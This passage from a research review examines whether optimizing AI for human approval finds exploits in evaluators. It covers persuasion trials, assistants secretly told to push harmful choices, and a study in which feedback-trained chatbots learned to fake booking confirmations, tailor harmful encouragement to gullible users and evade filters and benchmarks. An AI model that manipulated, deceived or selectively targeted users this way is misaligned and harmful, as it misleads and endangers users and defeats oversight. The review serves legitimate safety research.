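The sneaky model shows what training can do when it directly rewards convincing errors. Ordinary approval training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are correct, so a model that can solve the problem can earn the reward without misleading anyone. Kirchner's experiment also used short problems with answers that a computer could check, and its human raters were in a hurry. Like the experiment by Wen and colleagues, it supports the weak claim but doesn't test whether a careful person with enough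 time would have found the errors.

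## Persuasion trials: how far optimized messages move people

The training experiments tested small models on a few dozen evaluators, while persuasion trials have used much stronger models and tens of thousands of people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a conversation with an AI that argues for a position, then compare their opinions with those of a control group. Most of these trials are about politics, where there are no agreed correct answers, so a change of opinion shows that the AI influenced someone but not necessarily that it led them into error.

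*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three persuasion experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the opinion again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion about 9 points toward the model's side, relative to the control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

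### Picking the best of twelve replies

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers built a search that resembles best-of-n sampling.

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, and recorded how each person's opinion changed.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. It read a conversation up to a given point and predicted how persuasive it would turn out to be.
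3. In new conversations, a model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment. The participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

The reward model served the same purpose as the learner model in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, but it predicted changes of opinion instead of choices in a game. The researchers then tested the selected replies on new people, so lucky selection can't explain the results.

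The search added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

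We can use KL divergence to compare this search with the overoptimization experiments. Picking the best of 12 replies adds at most 1.6 nats per turn, or about 11 nats over seven turns. That is slightly more than Gao and colleagues reached by choosing among 60,000 answers, and this search moved opinion by two or three points. A stronger search might move it further, since this one compared only replies to the same instructions and didn't train the persuading model by reinforcement learning.

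The researchers also tested other ways to increase persuasion and used a language model with web search to check the AI systems' claims.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
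| Reward model, on Llama models | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, on Llama models | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points higher |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | Not given |

The personalized versions used the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and some also used age, politics and other details. The researchers tried putting this information in the instructions, the fine-tuning data and the reward model, but none of these methods added more than a point.

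Factual-sounding claims persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model also favored replies with more claims, but it added only about one claim per conversation to the Llama models' output. At 0.3 points per claim, the added claims would explain about a seventh of the reward model's effect, so it was probably also selecting for something else.

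It isn't clear that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect of packing in more claims. An evaluator who approved such output would still approve more false statements. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

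### Debate champions and canvassers

A shift of 9 or 16 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people on ten UK policy questions. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to argue using information.

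| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. No individual persuader in these two rounds had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

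In a further experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group (95% confidence interval 17 to 26). Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence (2 to 12).

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The chat software may have widened the speed gap, since it didn't let human persuaders paste in prepared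 text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This is the trials' most worrying result for human oversight, because a rater who responds to the amount of apparent evidence would reward a model for producing more of it, whether or not it was true. But this weakness is broad and familiar, and the trials were unlikely to uncover a stranger one because the researchers told every model to rely on information.

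### Arguing for the wrong answer

Quiz questions have known answers, so they can show whether persuasion produces errors. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Participants knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful" and weren't allowed to search the web.

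| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude seems to have moved people slightly more when it argued for the wrong answer (15 points) than for the right one (12 points). But people who answered alone were already right 70% of the time, which left much less room for improvement than for decline. Claude's honest arguments corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its dishonest ones spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. The figures for human persuaders were 26% and 11%. Both kinds of persuader succeeded more often when they were right, so by that measure the quiz takers' own reasoning gave them some protection. It protected them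 less well against Claude, whose dishonest arguments spoiled twice the share of right answers that the human persuaders' did.

Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions when it argued for wrong answers. Short quizzes may therefore overstate how well it would persuade someone who deals with it every day.

Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and that this partly accounted for its advantage. In the 2026 trials, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did and still outperformed them. Confident wording may matter more in a short exchange about a trivia question than in a long political argument, but neither experiment varied it directly. The problem extends beyond trivia. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report from three experiments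 with 2,724 Americans that models can talk people into conspiracy theories.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

People who consult an assistant usually don't expect it to take a side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but continuing subscription fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one secretly instructed to promote a particular harmful option.

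In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, a difference of 33.1 points, but its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of 26.5 points. A third assistant, which had a hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, did no better than the manipulative assistant with only a hidden goal. Most people found both manipulative assistants helpful. Among the shoppers, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics.

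These are large effects, but participants had no money at stake, and the products had no names or brands to look up. The researchers also decided which option was best, which is easy to defend when a product exceeds the stated budget but less so when the choice is how to handle a quarrel with a friend. All three assistants had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped.

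### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Larger models might keep getting more persuasive, or they might reach a limit on how far messages can move people. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. They found sharply diminishing returns to model size, with the best models barely more persuasive than ones a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they more reliably stayed on topic and wrote coherently, which leaves little to gain once a model can do both.

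Conversations leave more room for improvement, but larger models are still only modestly more persuasive. The 2025 trials found a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the trials found no reliable effect of size. However, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points despite being about the same size. The evidence about size therefore doesn't rule out large gains from a change in training, such as approval training.

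In the 2026 trials, AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points in the comparisons with laypeople and debaters, similar to the 15.9 points from the most persuasive conversations of 2025. This might be an early sign of a plateau, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different issues and participants.

Reading speed may also limit how much an AI can persuade someone in one conversation. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, which most people need around eight minutes to read. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, it can't add many more before people stop reading. It could still choose better claims or return for another conversation.

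### What the skeptics predicted

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has long argued that people are hard to fool. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews evidence that people check messages against their existing beliefs and adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in an interview about his later book, summarizes him as arguing that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

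The trials fit parts of this account. Quiz takers resisted false arguments better than true ones, and the political effects, though large for a 15-minute conversation, had mostly faded when researchers contacted people again months later. But the 2026 results cast doubt on how well the checks work on unfamiliar facts, since participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Someone who knows nothing about hospital waiting times has no background belief to compare with a made-up figure. Participants in the experiments also couldn't judge the source, because they didn't know what they were talking to.

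Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that optimizing conversational AI to be useful may also give it characteristics that bypass these checks, without any intent to deceive. If so, Mercier's findings about human communicators may not apply to chatbots. The argument is conceptual, and the trials didn't test it directly.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict more specifically in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This quotation comes from a reader who quotes the prediction on their site, AI Snake Oil. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, claims that the prediction is failing or soon will.

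The 2026 trials cast doubt on the forecast but don't refute it. AI beat trained persuaders, but changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interest, and most people who give 20 pence to a children's charity would probably stand by it. The quiz comes closer to a proper test, since anyone who accepted a false answer lost the chance of a reward. Claude beat the human persuaders there, but they were ordinary participants with no training. A proper test would let trained persuaders work in teams with tools, and the people they persuaded would lose something that mattered to them.

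### From opinions to verdicts

Even a large average shift in opinion may not give an AI control over an evaluator's verdict. Suppose evaluators score a faulty report from 0 to 100 and approve it at 70 or above. If their scores are spread evenly over the scale, a persuasive summary that adds 10 points to each score raises the approval rate from 30% to 40%. If everyone scored the report at 65, the same 10-point increase would lead all of them to approve it, and if everyone scored it at 20, none of them would.

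One result from the 2026 trials is closer to a verdict. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. That is too little to support the strong claim, because fewer than half switched even though the participants had no particular reason to resist and may have heard some good arguments.

Unlike these audiences, evaluators have the job of finding faults and can often look things up or ask a colleague, which should help them. Paying them for accuracy isn't enough by itself, because the quiz takers and the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had that incentive and still made more errors. Time may matter more. An AI can produce the 37 claims in a typical conversation in seconds, but an evaluator who spent two minutes checking each one would need about an hour and a quarter.

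## Exploits that work on most people and exploits fitted to one person

An exploit that works on most people is universal, and one fitted to a single person or a narrow group is personalized. A made-up statistic could mislead almost any reader in a hurry, while praise for a plan to gamble with the rent money will probably earn a good rating only from someone who wants to hear it. To learn a personalized exploit, a model needs some clue about who will judge its output. Paid raters usually give it none, but people who use a chatbot reveal a lot about themselves, and many chatbots let them rate each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

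### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from such ratings. Companies have good reasons to train on them, since they are free and reflect how satisfied users are. Language models played all the users in the experiment, so it shows what a chatbot can learn when some users reward bad behavior, but not how many real people would reward it.

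The training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talked with many simulated users. It started out as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
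4. An update made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. The method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, doesn't need two answers to the same request, which suits the ratings that companies get from users.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. In all four settings, the chatbot learned to do something harmful or dishonest.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
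|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
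| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was a clever plan. The original model behaved well in nearly all such conversations, and training explored only through random variation in the replies. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

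Some of these settings are artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, simulated users who took the risky step always enjoyed it, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how common it would be.

The false booking confirmation works on every user because none of them can see the error. Encouraging an addiction would not work on everyone, since many people would resent it. The researchers therefore used the therapy setting to test whether a chatbot would learn to tell users apart.

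### Singling out two users in a hundred

They divided the simulated users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans, and others, who didn't. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user. Notes on gameable users included a trait suggesting that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while notes on the others suggested independence.

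Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

A small example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points. Encouraging only the gameable 2% would raise it by 0.06, which is a tiny gain but still the best available. The way examples were selected may have strengthened the effect. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up examples, so the gameable 2% could have supplied almost a third of those examples if the researchers ranked all conversations together.

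In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues that distinguished them. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use color faster than it had learned to use gullibility. They suggest that calling someone gullible may have made the model more careful at first. When there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot could tell the groups apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

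At those rates, 79% of the harmful conversations were with gameable users. If gameable users made up only 2% of the population and the chatbot was no better at spotting them, only 7% of the harmful conversations would be with them, and encouragement would lose far more from bad ratings than it gained. The result with 2% therefore depends on the chatbot having a fairly clear clue about who is gameable, which it might have if it remembers earlier conversations.

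Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people because they would have had to release each new version of a worsening chatbot, which would be expensive and might be unethical. They cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as support from real evaluators, but the model in that experiment had no information about individual evaluators, so it could not single anyone out, and the result is evidence only for universal exploits. A later section covers what happened when companies trained chatbots on real users' votes.

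### Safeguards that hid the problem

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

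The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that turned the removed conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

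After filtering stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, it learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behavior, even though the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding an error was deception. A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never realize that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

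Standard tests also missed most of the change. Two tests measured sycophancy, for instance by checking if a model's quiz answers changed when the user suggested an answer, and a third measured toxic language. Scores often stayed about the same even after training with only gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions did not contain the clues that triggered the harmful behavior. Even a test on a representative sample of users would find harmful replies in at most about 2% of conversations, so the average would look reassuring.

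Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, in one case arguing that a man recovering from addiction needed methamphetamine to keep his job. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapse. The researchers caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

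### Do tailored messages work better on people?

Personalized exploits are a serious concern only if people differ enough in what persuades them. Several studies have compared messages tailored to the reader with other messages, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested 8,587 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. GPT-4 wrote the messages, in some cases using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), 1,788 people across four sets of studies judged advertisements and appeals that ChatGPT had written for particular personality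 traits or moral values. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including gender, education and political affiliation.

| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 1 to 9 demographic and political facts | Untailored message | Support for a policy | 4.8 points against 6.2, not a significant difference |
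| Matz and colleagues, earlier studies | One trait or outlook | Mainly messages for other traits | Mainly rated persuasiveness | Matching often helped |
| Matz and colleagues, final study | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Rated persuasiveness and willingness to pay | Better for a trip to Rome, no significant difference for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Untailored GPT-4 | Agreement after a debate | Tailoring helped (p = 0.04) |

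The studies disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different things. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to the right facts about the reader moved opinion by 5.6 points and messages tailored to the wrong facts by only 1.0. Untailored messages moved it by 8.4 points, so GPT-4 would have done better without knowing anything about the reader. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared messages for different traits with one another, so an introvert might have preferred the introverts' advertisement because it was especially good or because the extraverts' version was off-putting. The final study did include a generic advertisement, and people in that study offered $117 more for the weekend in Rome after reading the tailored version.

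The best-known figure from Salvi and colleagues compares tailored GPT-4 with human opponents, not with untailored GPT-4. Tailored GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of getting more agreement. Untailored GPT-4 had 22% higher odds than a human, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the two odds ratios gives the tailored version about 49% higher odds than the untailored one. This is still a large estimate, but it rests on only 150 people in each group.

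Researchers also disagree about which personal information matters. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) respond to the criticism that they used simple demographics instead of psychological traits and barely tailored the messages. They agree that the tailoring may have been too weak, but point out that party, age and race strongly affect political attitudes and are what real campaigns know about voters. The type of information can't be the whole explanation for the different results, because Salvi and colleagues used similar facts and found an advantage.

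The debate format might matter because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right point for a particular person may have counted for more than in a 200-word message, which has room for several points. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the tailored version raised different issues, since its writing style was about the same. But conversation doesn't always make tailoring effective. In the largest trials of AI persuasion, personal information added less than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

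### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

Tailoring tends to look more effective when researchers ask people how persuasive a message is than when they measure its effects. In one study by Matz and colleagues, each person saw only one version of a message. People rated versions that matched them as more effective, but weren't significantly more willing to spend money. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when they matched the person's personality.

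More recent work also finds that changing how an assistant communicates can affect one of these outcomes without clearly affecting another. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) varied an assistant's warmth and whether it related its message to the person's interests and background, in an experiment with 407 people. The cues that changed persuasion had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the assistant.

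Ratings of persuasiveness are weak evidence that tailored messages could sway an election, but they are more relevant to approval training, which rewards ratings directly. A tailored answer that someone finds more convincing will get a thumbs up even if it doesn't change their beliefs. However, these studies asked people to rate advertisements and political appeals, and someone checking a proof might be less easily swayed by a style they like.

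Telling people that a message is tailored may not weaken its effect much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities, and found no significant change in the effect of matching advertisements to personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements and found a similar result.

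On average, then, tailoring a good generic message to a few facts about the reader seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. In the choice games, likewise, a fixed schedule of rewards steered people nearly as well as programs that adapted to each player. But an average can hide a susceptible minority like the one in the simulated therapy conversations. The average gain of 0.4 points in the largest trials would also result if tailoring moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else.

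### When a second opinion helps

Whether an exploit is universal or personalized determines how much protection a panel of reviewers provides. Suppose five people vote on whether to approve a faulty output, and each has a 30% chance of being fooled. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are fooled is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 16%.

If the output instead fools all the reviewers or none of them, the chance is 30%, the same as for one reviewer. Real reviewers share only some of their errors, so the table includes a case in which half of the faulty outputs fool everyone or no one and the other half cause independent errors.

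| Reviewers | Independent errors | Half and half | All fooled or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| 11 | 8% | 19% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 16% | 30% |

In the half-and-half case, adding reviewers cannot bring the rate below 15%. A panel does much better against an exploit fitted to one of its members. If an output has a 90% chance of fooling that person and a 10% chance of fooling each of the other four, it fools a majority only about 5% of the time.

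Some evidence suggests that real reviewers share errors. In the programming pilot by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts correlated with correctness at 0.49. If only correctness linked their verdicts, two evaluators' verdicts would correlate with each other at about 0.49², or 0.24, but they correlated at 0.63. The evaluators presumably shared habits, such as relying on simple tests.

A more varied panel might share fewer errors, but variety in age or politics may not be enough. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that persuasive political messages tend to move demographic groups in broadly similar ways.

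Ordinary approval training may make this worse by favoring exploits that work on most people. A model that doesn't know who will rate its output can't fit an exploit to that person, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can only learn exploits that work on average across the pool of raters. A panel drawn from the same pool protects least against those exploits. But when raters chat with the model before judging it, the conversation can reveal what appeals to them, which lets the model fit exploits to individual raters.

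Such conversations can also undermine a panel's protection against personalized exploits. If five reviewers each talk to the system separately, it can adapt to each of them. With a 90% chance of fooling each reviewer, it would fool a majority 99% of the time. If the other four instead read the first reviewer's conversation, and each still had only a 10% chance of being fooled by it, that would fall to about 5%.

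## Deployed systems: feeds and advertisements optimized for attention

For years, social media companies have used recommender systems to choose what each person sees. These systems show people posts, record what holds their attention and look for more of it. They optimize for clicks, comments and viewing time instead of approval, so feeds are only an indirect test of whether evaluators have adversarial inputs. But this search of human behavior has run for longer, and on more people, than any in a laboratory.

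### The recommender loop

The details vary between companies and change often, but a typical system repeats five steps:

1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, reply to it, share it or keep watching.
3. The system combines the predictions into a score, for example w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the probability of an action and each w is the value the company puts on it. The highest scores go to the top of the feed.
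4. The user scrolls, and the system records what they do.
5. Those records become training data for the next version of the model.

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

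A feed that learns from users' reactions has the same parts as approval training. Each post shown to a user is a query, the user's reaction is the answer, and the model that predicts reactions serves as the reward model. The ranking resembles best-of-n sampling because it picks from existing posts. An exploit would be a kind of post that reliably gets more attention than users think it deserves. For the reference judgment, researchers usually ask users whether they want to see such posts.

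Querying people through a feed takes almost no effort, because they provide data just by scrolling. In one six-month experiment, described below, 9,386 people produced 84 million engagement events. Feeds therefore aren't subject to the objection that human ratings are too scarce for a search to find much. The system also has a history of each user's behavior, which it could use to find exploits specific to that user.

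### What Twitter's ranking selected

If a feed exploits its users, it should favor posts that they react to but say they don't want. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

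The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
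| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to exploits. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, but they liked the political tweets it selected less than the recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, optimizing for attention seems to have worked against users' stated preferences, though the difference was small.

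A rival explanation is that people choose this material themselves. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected the site's recommendations. The comparison with recent tweets partly addresses this explanation, because those tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow. Someone might still follow an account and enjoy only its angriest tweets, so Milli and colleagues also asked about each tweet.

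They then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Stated preferences are therefore biased too, and a feed that satisfied them could leave people with a more one-sided view of politics. Because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, the experiment can't show what a platform could do with its full supply.

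### Facebook's change of formula

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and start helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. The company also had a commercial reason, since users had been commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, according to internal documents that Rachel Metz described for CNN Business.

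*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, describes the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook also multiplied the points according to how the people involved knew each other.

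These values strongly affect which posts do well. Suppose 10% of viewers like a photo of a friend's dog and 0.1% write a significant comment. Ignoring the multipliers, the photo earns 0.13 points per view (0.10 × 1 + 0.001 × 30). If 1% like an insulting post and 2% write a significant comment objecting to it, it earns 0.61 points per view, nearly five times as much.

BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about posts of this kind. One of BuzzFeed's own, about things white people are guilty of saying, received 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it. These critics disliked the post and said so, but the formula counted their comments as a success. This is a flaw in the measure, like the flaw in the reward models that gave high scores to gibberish, and isn't evidence that the readers' judgment was flawed.

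In tests in August 2018, Facebook found that people were spending less time on the site, as it had expected, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The change had benefits, since users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, but company researchers concluded that the effects of the weight on reshares and comments were greater than these benefits. They also concluded that misinformation and "toxicity" were especially common among reshared posts.

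The new formula also affected what people wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A ranking system can only choose among existing posts, but writers who see what succeeds will produce more of it, which makes them part of the search. These accounts come from parties and publishers with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen 13% in half a year. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

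In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts that it expected people to reshare widely, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it materially lowered the company's interaction metric.

### Experiments that change the feed

Ratings of individual posts can't show whether a feed changes people over time. To find out, researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users and compared those users with a control group.

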